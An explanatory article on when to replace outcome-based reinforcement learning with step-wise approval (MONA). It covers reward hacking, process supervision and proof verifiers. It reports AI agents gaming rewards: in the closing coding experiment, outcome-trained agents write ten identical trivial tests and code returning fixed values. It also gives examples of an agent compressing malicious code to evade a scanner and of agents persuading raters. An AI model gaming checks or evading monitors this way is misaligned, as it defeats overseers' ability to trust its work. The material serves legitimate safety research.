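# When to replace outcome-based training with step-wise approval

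## Outcome-based training, step-wise approval and the proposed conditions for switching

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by writing and running code or operating a computer.

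Most such training is outcome-based, meaning that the reward for a result also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. It can find strategies that nobody had thought of, and some of them earn a high score by means the developers would have rejected had they understood them. In an alternative called step-wise approval, an overseer judges each step without seeing what it later leads to, and only that judgement reinforces the step. The overseer may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure.

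*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known form of step-wise approval, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Google DeepMind published the paper on 22 January 2025, and it appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its advice on when a developer should prefer the method to outcome-based training depends on a few concepts from reinforcement learning.

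### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything it can take into account. For a language model, this means the instructions, its own earlier output and any replies from tools. The agent then takes an action, such as sending a message, running a command or writing a block of code. The environment responds with a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent did. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in a language model it is determined by the network's weights. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

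Training runs many episodes and makes the policy more likely to take actions with high returns. The designers' intentions affect this process only through the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly treats the reward function as what fundamentally dictates the policy's behaviour.

As Farquhar and colleagues use the term, a step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. Steps can vary greatly in length, whether measured in words or seconds. A two-thousand-word report is one step if nothing comes back while the agent writes it, whereas ten short commands, each followed by its output, make ten steps.

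### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want if they understood it. It comes from a gap between the observed reward, the score used in training, and true performance, how well the agent does what its designers want. In chess the gap hardly exists, because the rules define winning. In a computer game such as StarCraft, the designers may assume limits they don't state, such as a maximum number of actions per minute. For conversation or general computer use, nobody knows how to write a reward function that matches what the designers intend.

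Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step hack, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly. In a multi-step hack, the policy achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps. The hack requires at least two of those steps together, and none of them is enough alone. For example, an agent might write undemanding tests and then write code that only has to pass them.

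Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can damage the evaluation of a later one. A long sequence can also end in a situation that no human has seen before, where nobody knows what a good action looks like.

The paper's example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The scoring in Go is perfect, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the score is imperfect, an overseer cannot always tell whether a baffling strategy with a high return is a discovery or has reached a situation in which the score no longer measures anything useful.

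### The two objectives

Outcome-based training pushes the policy, in the state of the present step, towards the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})+\gamma^2\,r(s_{i+2},a_{i+2})+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r(s_T,a_T)\big].$$

Here *i* is the current step number, *s_i* is the state at that step and *a* is the action being considered. The reward function is *r*, so the first term is the action's immediate reward. The bracket adds up the rewards from later steps, up to the last step *T*, when the agent is in state *s_T* and its policy takes the action *a_T*. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, which is the average over the ways the episode might continue.

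MONA replaces this with the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

*r^I* is the instantaneous reward, which can be the same reward the environment gave before. *r^A* is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. There is no longer a sum over later steps. Without the approval term, the policy would be greedy, equivalent to setting *γ* to zero, and the agent would learn to prepare for the future only by luck.

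Suppose an agent has to forecast sales. It first chooses which past months its forecasting method will be tested on, then builds the method. Choosing easy months gets an approval of 0.5 and leads to an average test score of 0.9. Choosing representative months gets an approval of 0.6, because the overseer sees why they make a better test, and leads to an average score of 0.6. Outcome-based training without discounting adds approval and test score, which gives 1.4 for easy months and 1.2 for representative ones, so it reinforces choosing easy months. MONA trains this choice on approval alone, so it reinforces choosing representative months. It uses the test score only to train how the agent builds the method.

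The agent's foresight therefore comes from a person or model that predicts which actions will be useful and builds the prediction into the reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, which has the same short title as the paper, calls this "foresight-via-reward". The post distinguishes it from "foresight-via-optimization", in which training reinforces early actions that lead to higher reward later, whether or not anybody understands why they do. An agent trained with foresight-via-reward can still act over long periods. It can also work faster than its overseer, or propose a plan the overseer would not have thought of, provided the overseer can see why the plan should work.

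The paper proves that MONA yields a policy that is also optimal under the outcome-based objective if the approval equals the future reward expected under an optimal policy. No real overseer gives approval that accurate, and if the reward is flawed, the designers may want to avoid a policy that is optimal for it.

### Why approval has to come before the outcome

The approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. Suppose the overseer in the forecasting example waited for the test score and gave the choice of months a high approval whenever the score was high. The earlier step would then be rewarded for the later result, and the agent would again have a reason to select easy months. At the extreme, an overseer could let the whole episode run and calculate approval from the final reward exactly as outcome-based training does, which would make the two methods the same.

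This rules out some convenient techniques, such as scoring each step automatically by letting a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such scores because they come from outcomes, even though they are assigned to individual steps. They allow human ratings, a hand-written rule, another model's assessment or a lengthy research project on the likely effects of an action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of one of the original experiments, still treats how much dependence on outcomes is safe between these extremes as an open problem.

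### Feedback on steps and the flow of rewards

Process supervision, which means giving feedback on individual steps, is easy to confuse with step-wise approval. A developer decides separately whether to give steps their own feedback and whether to credit later rewards to earlier steps.

| | Later rewards also reinforce earlier steps | Each reward reinforces only its own step |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback only at the end** | Outcome-based training on a final score | Only the last step receives any training signal |
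| **Feedback on every step** | Process supervision within outcome-based training | Step-wise approval, provided the feedback does not come from outcomes |

Much work on process supervision belongs in the lower left cell, and it is usually meant to help the model learn. A single score at the end of a long task gives little indication of which step went wrong, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes step-wise progress signals as a way to speed up learning. These rewards are harder to specify, because making them accurate at each step takes domain expertise and careful annotation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, has a category for hybrids of process and outcome rewards, including a code generation method that makes the process reward conditional on the result of running the code.

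*Stop Summation* (2025) shows what can go wrong when the scores of later steps affect the value of earlier ones. It studies process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a piece of reasoning. The standard procedure values a step by the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on. This led language models to pursue high-scoring steps for their own sake, so much that training collapsed almost at once. The paper proposes valuing a step by the lowest of the future rewards instead. This worked much better, and adding a small share of checkable final answers reduced this reward hacking further. Later rewards still determine the value of earlier steps, so the remedy is a better form of outcome-based training rather than step-wise approval.

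Farquhar and colleagues argue that step feedback alone does not remove multi-step hacking. If later rewards still reinforce earlier steps, training favours a process that both looks good and achieves a high final score, and a disguised hack does both. To isolate this effect, their main experiments give the outcome-trained agent and the MONA agent exactly the same feedback, so the two differ only in how far back rewards are credited.

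### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea predates the paper. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to achieve a goal. The difference matters when the agent knows more than the overseer. A goal-directed agent may act on a consequence the overseer would never have foreseen, but an approval-directed agent has no reason to do so unless it can make the overseer understand why that consequence matters.

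In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one author traced the method to Christiano, partly by way of Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on process feedback at DeepMind. A reader recalled writing about the same idea under the name "process-based supervision", and the author agreed that it was the same. Some of the confusion over terms arose because people concerned with safety had used that phrase for training without any outcome feedback, and it later came to cover all kinds of step-level scores.

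The 2025 paper added a precise objective, a clear distinction from other methods called process supervision, and experiments. An objection Richard Ngo made in 2020 also carries over to the paper. He argued that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted model, since a model may learn to plan on its own while it works.

### What each agent gains by influencing the future

The paper makes its claim about incentives precise using a tool from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and others are utility nodes, which represent the quantities the agent is trained to maximize. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the effect of its decision on that variable, taken by itself, changes its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues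 prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system can earn more reward by changing the user's opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this redesign as a special case of MONA in which approval entirely replaces the environment's reward.

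Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies the same test to an agent that acts over many steps. (In its diagram, *s_i* is the state that the action *a_i* leads to, whereas in the objectives above it is the state in which the agent acts.) Under outcome-based training, every later reward is a utility node. Each state affects the next state and a reward, so paths run from the present action through all later states to all later rewards, and the agent can gain by influencing any of them. Under MONA, the only utility nodes are the present instantaneous reward and the present approval, so the agent can gain only by influencing those two rewards and the state that its action immediately produces.

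In the forecasting example, an outcome-trained agent selects months to raise the later test score, whereas a MONA agent selects them only to get approval for the selection.

The theorem rules out an incentive wherever the diagram has no path, whatever the numerical values, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues note that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The theorem also does not rule out side effects. A MONA agent's training gives it no reward for changing later states, but the agent may still change them, even in a regular and harmful way.

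Two further gaps remain. First, a MONA agent still gains by influencing the approval of its current action, so it has an incentive to convince a human rater that a poor action is good. Second, an agent can behave in a way that it has no incentive to. It can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good in the short term. A model may also have acquired goals that differ from its reward, and may choose a step that commits its later behaviour to them. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that training has searched for, because long plans that look good but are bad are unlikely to arise by chance.

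### The two assumptions behind the method

MONA does not reduce single-step hacks. It therefore counts as progress only if single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences of actions, and if single-step hacks are typically less dangerous than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues state both assumptions in the blog post.

They argue that a single action is easier to evaluate because it offers fewer ways to undermine the judgement or tamper with a sensor, and because it starts from a situation the overseer can still examine. They consider step-wise approval less dangerous because the developer chooses the size of the steps and can keep each one's effect small. Rewarding distant outcomes also strengthens the incentive to pursue aims that serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. An agent that games the rating of its current step is more likely to produce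 something useless.

The arguments are plausible, but the experiments do not measure either assumption directly. Both assumptions depend on the size of the step. If a single step can include a whole software project, it is hardly easier to judge than a long plan, and a hack within it could do as much damage. The paper therefore recommends reducing the step to the largest unit designers can evaluate accurately, which may be very small in some kinds of work.

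### The conditions for switching

An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less observed reward than one trained to maximize the total. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call MONA "most valuable when outcome evaluations are imperfect" and developers also do not trust their own ability "to evaluate the safety and quality of the steps" that agents take.

They add that developers who cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures on some safety property, and who do not trust their monitor to catch every failure, may need MONA earlier than others. For the systems of early 2025 in general, the authors thought MONA was probably unnecessary and recommended better monitoring first.

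The condition on outcomes is easy to understand. If the score captures exactly what the designers want, as in Go, a high-scoring strategy does no harm even if nobody understands it, so there is no reason to give it up. The condition on steps is more puzzling, because MONA relies on an overseer's judgement of steps, yet the paper recommends it to people who do not trust their own judgement of steps. If that judgement is so poor, it is not obvious why anyone should train on it.

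An overseer can fail to notice either the flaws in a bad step or the merits of a good one. Outcome-based training with a monitor or a step score is vulnerable to the first failure, because a step that contributes to a high final score gains from that score unless somebody recognizes the step as bad and penalizes it. Under MONA, a step gains only if the overseer sees a reason in its favour, so a step in which the overseer sees nothing wrong but nothing useful gets no advantage over the alternatives.

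The paper's example is an agent that sends out malicious code and can hide it from a scanner by compressing it. If training rewards the eventual profit and penalizes only what the scanner catches, the agent can learn to compress the code, since this leads to profit without a penalty. To prevent this, somebody would have to think of compression beforehand or notice it afterwards. Under MONA, the overseer doesn't need to have thought of it. Compressed code does not look more useful for the task than uncompressed code, so it earns no extra approval, and the later profit does not count toward the reward for compressing.

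The same holds for the sales forecast. Suppose the overseer had noticed no difference between easy and representative months and had given both an approval of 0.5. MONA would then not have pushed the agent towards either, but outcome-based training would still have pushed it towards the easy months, which scored 1.4 against 1.1 for the representative ones.

So the condition cannot mean that the overseer's judgement is worthless. If approval bore no relation to usefulness, the agent would learn nothing useful from it, and if approval had a predictable bias, the agent would learn to exploit that bias, which is a single-step hack. The method suits an overseer who can usually recognize a helpful step but cannot be relied on to recognize every harmful one. This is common. For example, a manager can often tell whether a proposed next step makes sense without being able to list every way a subordinate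 might cheat.

Even such an overseer will sometimes approve a step that has a good visible reason and a harmful effect nobody noticed. MONA does not filter out that harm. It only ensures that if the harm leads to a higher reward later, that reward does not make the step more likely. Later success also does not reinforce a good step whose point the overseer missed, so the method loses performance there.

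## Mathematics problems: when the final answer can be checked

A school word problem usually has a single number as its answer, so a program can check a model's answer with very little computation. Among the tasks used to train language models, such problems come close to Go, where the score captures what the designers want. MONA's condition on outcomes is therefore barely met, and outcome-based training should be the better choice.

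Researchers who study mathematical reasoning call each line of a solution a step, but in MONA, a solution that the model writes without interruption is a single step. MONA and outcome-based training therefore have the same objective for such a solution if the only reward is the answer score. To get step-wise approval of the reasoning, a developer has to split the solution into lines and find somebody or something to judge each one.

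### Step labels compared with answer labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model answered incorrectly, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong line of reasoning.

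Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, either a false statement or a line that had to be undone to reach the right solution. They annotated 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which scores another model's output. They trained a second reward model only on whether each solution's final answer was right. In the comparisons below, the system wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then selected one, either by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

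| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement of correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement of correct answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement by the answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
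| Imitation, then reinforcement by the step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Answer feedback produced nearly as many right answers as imitation of full human solutions, but considerably more faulty reasoning. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that the reward model that had never seen a step label did as well as the one trained on them. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be true only in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, a model might raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. The trace error rates are also noisy. The 3.8% in the last row could be anything from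 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

The study tested process supervision rather than MONA, though the training in the last row comes close to step-wise approval. For that row, the study treated each line as a separate episode, sampled 96 candidates for the next line and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest score. But with a reliable answer check there was hardly any multi-step hacking to prevent, so the result provides little evidence about MONA's main benefit. In early experiments, using a reward model to select line by line instead of among complete solutions raised the final-answer error by one to two percentage points, which is a slight hint that MONA may also reduce accuracy.

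In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human step labels, released as the dataset PRM800K. A reward model trained on these labels selected a correct solution for 78% of a representative sample of test problems, compared with about 72% for one trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the relative gain at about 8%, and estimates that matching it by training a larger model would have taken roughly eight times the compute. This was also process supervision, and the reward models chose among solutions that another model had already written, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model trains against step scores and learns to exploit errors in them.

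### The turn to checked answers

Developers soon turned to rewarding final results instead of steps, although the 2023 result had seemed to favour step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from two rewards. One was for a correct result, which a program checked, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

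DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models, and it gives three reasons for abandoning them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the whole process. The company describes these as setbacks from early development and does not conclude that the approach can't work.

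The first two reasons concern the resources needed for step feedback, and they apply to any method that uses it, including MONA. The third concerns single-step hacks. If a learned judge gives high scores to lines that merely sound rigorous, a model trained on those scores will learn to write such lines, even if no later reward affects earlier lines. DeepSeek met the same problem outside mathematics. It did use learned reward models for general questions, but it used their preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against relying on step-level reward models as the main source of reward. By September 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) had called reinforcement learning on checkable rewards the dominant recipe for training mathematical reasoning.

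### Whether step feedback makes learning easier

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines mathematically whether a learner needs feedback on each step or only a single score at the end. It considers a fixed collection of recorded episodes, each with only its total reward. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The learner can work out which steps earned the reward from many overlapping episodes, though not from a single one.

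They prove that, with high probability, the fitted step rewards predict the value of a policy *π* with an error of at most

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

*J(π)* is the policy's true expected total reward, and the other *J* is the value predicted from the fitted rewards. *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *n* is the number of recorded episodes, and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and ≲ omits a constant factor. *C(π)* measures how well the records cover the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, across all actions in all states, of how often the policy takes the action to how often the action occurs in the records.

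Quadrupling the number of episodes halves this bound. More importantly, the records need to cover only the individual actions the policy takes, not the whole sequences of actions that a simpler analysis would require, and the difference can be exponential. A developer can therefore fill in the missing step rewards and use any method designed for step feedback, and the extra data needed grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. Jia and colleagues conclude that where step feedback has worked better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a basic shortage of information.

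The theorem assumes that the data have already been collected, that they cover the relevant actions, and that each total is the sum of true step rewards, which one of the candidate functions describes exactly. The coverage assumption is a problem for language models because, if every word counts as an action, the state contains all the text so far. Covering the last action then means covering the whole text, and the exponential advantage largely disappears.

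An agent that explores and gathers its own data may also do worse when it sees only total rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from totals in many such problems. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the learner sees only the total, but roughly quadratically if it sees the reward for each step.

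These results concern how much a learner can find out about a correct reward. If the recorded totals were flawed, the same fitting procedure would find step rewards that add up to the flawed totals. The theorem therefore weakens the case for collecting step labels to speed up learning, but it doesn't affect the argument for MONA, which concerns what training reinforces when the score is wrong.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

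Even a program that only compares two answers can make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a form the program doesn't recognize. Such errors tend to be systematic, and *Where the Verifier Fails* cites research in which repeatedly accepting wrong answers caused anything from stalled progress to a collapse of training. In that research, the pattern of the errors mattered more than their overall rate. Developers can test for these errors by rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form to see whether the program still accepts it, or by changing the answer's meaning to see whether the program rejects it.

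The check's other weakness is that it covers only the final answer, and a better program cannot fix this. In one solution from the 2022 DeepMind study, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but in an earlier step it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". Reinforcing correct answers rewards this solution as much as a sensible one.

How often models reach the right answer without sound reasoning varies widely between models and problems. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience of mathematics olympiads graded 5,062 proofs by language models. On the problems that also had a final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the judges also required a valid proof, but OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much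 larger gap on inequalities, where Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly but also had sound steps in only 6.0%. These models are now old, but *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also reports solutions by Gemini 3 Flash that reached the correct answer without justifying it.

None of this is a failure for somebody who needs only the number, but it matters to a student who wants to learn the method and to a developer who reads the reasoning to see how the model works. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether training on answers makes the written reasoning more informative. In one test, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked how much the model's answer changed. In the other, a second model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without seeing the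 question. Training a three-billion-parameter model reduced how much the reasoning influenced the answer in 19 of 40 tasks, and made the reasoning less sufficient on its own in 17. Adding rewards for both properties improved them without reducing accuracy.

That remedy changes what the score measures but keeps outcome-based training. Shortening the optimization horizon would not have helped by itself, because a solution written in one go is a single step. A right answer with bad reasoning is therefore at worst a single-step hack, which MONA does not reduce.

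### Scoring a proof that has no final answer

Many problems require a proof, so there is no number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, called the verifier, to grade the whole argument. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier learned to list the flaws in each proof and predict the expert's grade. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the two grades.

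The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

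The team then trained the proof-writing model against the verifier. The model had to write a proof and an assessment of that proof, with weights of 0.76 and 0.24 in the reward, so admitting a flaw brought a higher reward than denying it. As the proofs became harder to grade, the team had the verifier examine each one many times. If enough of the reports giving the lowest grade held up under meta-verification, the proof received that grade. If no report of a flaw held up, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

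With a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's grades. Shao and colleagues improved the outcome score, since each whole proof still received a single grade, and did not need to limit how far back rewards reach.

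The evidence is mixed on whether a model can grade well enough for this. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8% accuracy, about the rate at which two human judges agreed. But a grader with high average accuracy can still make regular mistakes that training can exploit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that looked complete, and treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that model judges of university-level proofs gave credit for coherent but irrelevant mathematics.

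Other researchers have returned to individual steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to label each step of a written proof. On a faulty proof, the step part of the verifier's reward is the share of correct steps it recognizes multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it recognizes, so a verifier that labels every step correct gets zero for that part. *VeriLogic* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model that does the reasoning. The model submits proofs along separate lines of argument, and a program checks them. If a verdict is right but its proof fails, the model gets credit only for the verdict. The method also rewards the final answer, and it does not check every sentence.

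Step rewards are often combined with outcome labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method that derives step rewards from answer labels. These rewards therefore depend on the outcome, which MONA forbids. It is also unclear how much step rewards add in mathematics, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) still called their effect an open question in July 2026.

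### Proofs that a computer checks

Writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle removes the doubt about judging steps, because a computer can check each line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a simple example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, repeats A from the first line, and concludes by a named rule of logic that B implies A. Each line follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a single invalid line makes the whole proof fail.

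A pass therefore shows that every step is correct, as well as the result. The developer does not need to trust anybody's judgement of the steps, so MONA's second condition, distrust of that judgement, does not arise. The remaining risk is that somebody translates the theorem into the formal language incorrectly, so that a correct proof of the wrong theorem gets full marks.

A proof checker can establish that each line is valid but not that it helps, so checking every line differs from step-wise approval. A model rewarded only for valid lines could write true but irrelevant ones indefinitely. MONA's approval is an estimate of usefulness, which would have to come from a person or another model. Such an estimate can be wrong, and there is little reason to use it when the finished proof can be checked exactly.

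Exact checking has drawbacks. In mid-2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems from one collection as the best model that wrote formal proofs. A perfect checker also does not guarantee that what a model learns will carry over to new problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, but the model overfitted. Its score on problems kept out of training peaked at 0.581, while its score on the training problems continued to improve. Judging the steps separately would not obviously fix this.

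*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to extend exact checking to the steps of other tasks by using a program to test whether each step meets a declared specification. It notes that, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers estimate this from eventual outcomes. Using such estimates would make step-wise approval depend on later results, which it is supposed to avoid.

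### What step labels are worth here

Developers have little reason to switch to step-wise approval for problems with a checkable answer. The score is close to what they want, and better checking programs can fix most of its known errors. People can also judge the steps of school problems fairly well, whereas MONA is meant for developers who do not trust their own judgement of steps. An undetected failure also does little harm in training, because a bad solution does nothing by itself and somebody can examine it again later.

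Step labels, however, take a lot of human work. An answer label in the 2022 study took one to four tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while a full human solution took hundreds. The OpenAI team needed roughly 800,000 judgements to improve solution selection by about six percentage points. That work may be worthwhile when people need the reasoning itself, as in teaching. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a "reliable and complete evaluation metric is available". Checking the final answer is a complete evaluation of a calculation but not of a proof. For proofs, it is more direct to grade the whole argument or have a computer check it.

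Multi-step hacking is dangerous when a model's early steps can change how its final answer is checked. Ordinary mathematics problems also don't allow this, because the correct answer is stored where the model can't alter it. An agent that produces part of its own test can influence the check.

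## A coding agent that writes its own tests

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests for a program before the program itself. Farquhar and colleagues turned this practice into a two-step task for a language model, which first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. The model can therefore raise its score by making the tests easy.

### The task and its rewards

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model from 2024. It received a short programming problem in plain English, such as deciding whether three side lengths form an isosceles triangle. In the first step, it wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. In the second step, it received the problem again with its tests and wrote the code.

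A fixed copy of the same model judged each test by checking whether the problem allowed the input and whether the expected output was right. A test earned 1 point if it met both conditions, 0.3 if it met only one and nothing if it met neither. The test score was the average of these points, with small deductions for bad formatting or the wrong number of tests. It counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. The scoring deliberately left out coverage, which is how well a set of tests represents the inputs a program has to handle, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks.

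The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. To measure true performance, the researchers ran the code on separate tests that did not affect the reward.

The researchers had to build much of the problem set themselves. They started from Mostly Basic Python Problems, a public collection, but found that many of its tests were wrong and that expert programmers could not interpret some of its problems. A larger Gemini model rewrote the problems, added new ones and wrote 20 solutions to each. The researchers kept a problem only if one group of solutions that behaved alike was clearly larger than any other, which suggested that the wording had one natural reading. This left 1,149 problems, 649 of them for training.

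Both training methods used the same rewards. For MONA, the researchers cut each finished episode into two one-step episodes before updating the model, so the code score reinforced the tests only under outcome-based training. They treated the test score as a form of approval, since good tests contribute only indirectly to correct code.

### What the two agents learned

The researchers trained ten agents with each method, varying the order of the problems and the random choices in the model's output. The outcome-trained agents got high observed reward, but their code did badly on the held-out tests. The MONA agents got less observed reward but wrote much better code, so a developer who saw only the observed reward would have chosen the wrong method.

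The agents' output shows how this happened. Both kinds of agent began with obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. After 300 to 400 training updates, both wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One task was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The outcome-trained agent tested it only on single words and an empty text. The MONA agent also tested it on whole sentences, single letters and a lone space.

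After about 500 updates, the outcome-trained agent was openly hacking the reward. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every time. Later it settled on a simpler routine for all problems, repeating one test ten times and writing code that always returned the same value. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function and kept improving throughout training.

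The easy tests also trained the agent to write bad code. A program that really sorts would have passed the ten identical tests too, so it would have earned no more for passing them than the wrong program did. Its total reward would have been 0.016 lower because of the length penalty, since calling the sorting function takes eight more characters.

### Why outcome-based training favours easy tests

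The following numbers are illustrative and leave out the length penalty. Suppose an agent can write either easy or thorough tests. All the tests are valid and correct, so either set earns the full test score of 0.1. The agent's code passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones.

| Tests | Test score | Code score | Reward reinforcing the tests: outcome-based | Reward reinforcing the tests: MONA |
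|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Outcome-based training favours the easy tests by 0.3. Giving the test score more weight would not narrow this gap, because the judge rates both sets of tests equally. If the test score counted as much as the code score, the totals would be 2.0 and 1.7, still 0.3 apart.

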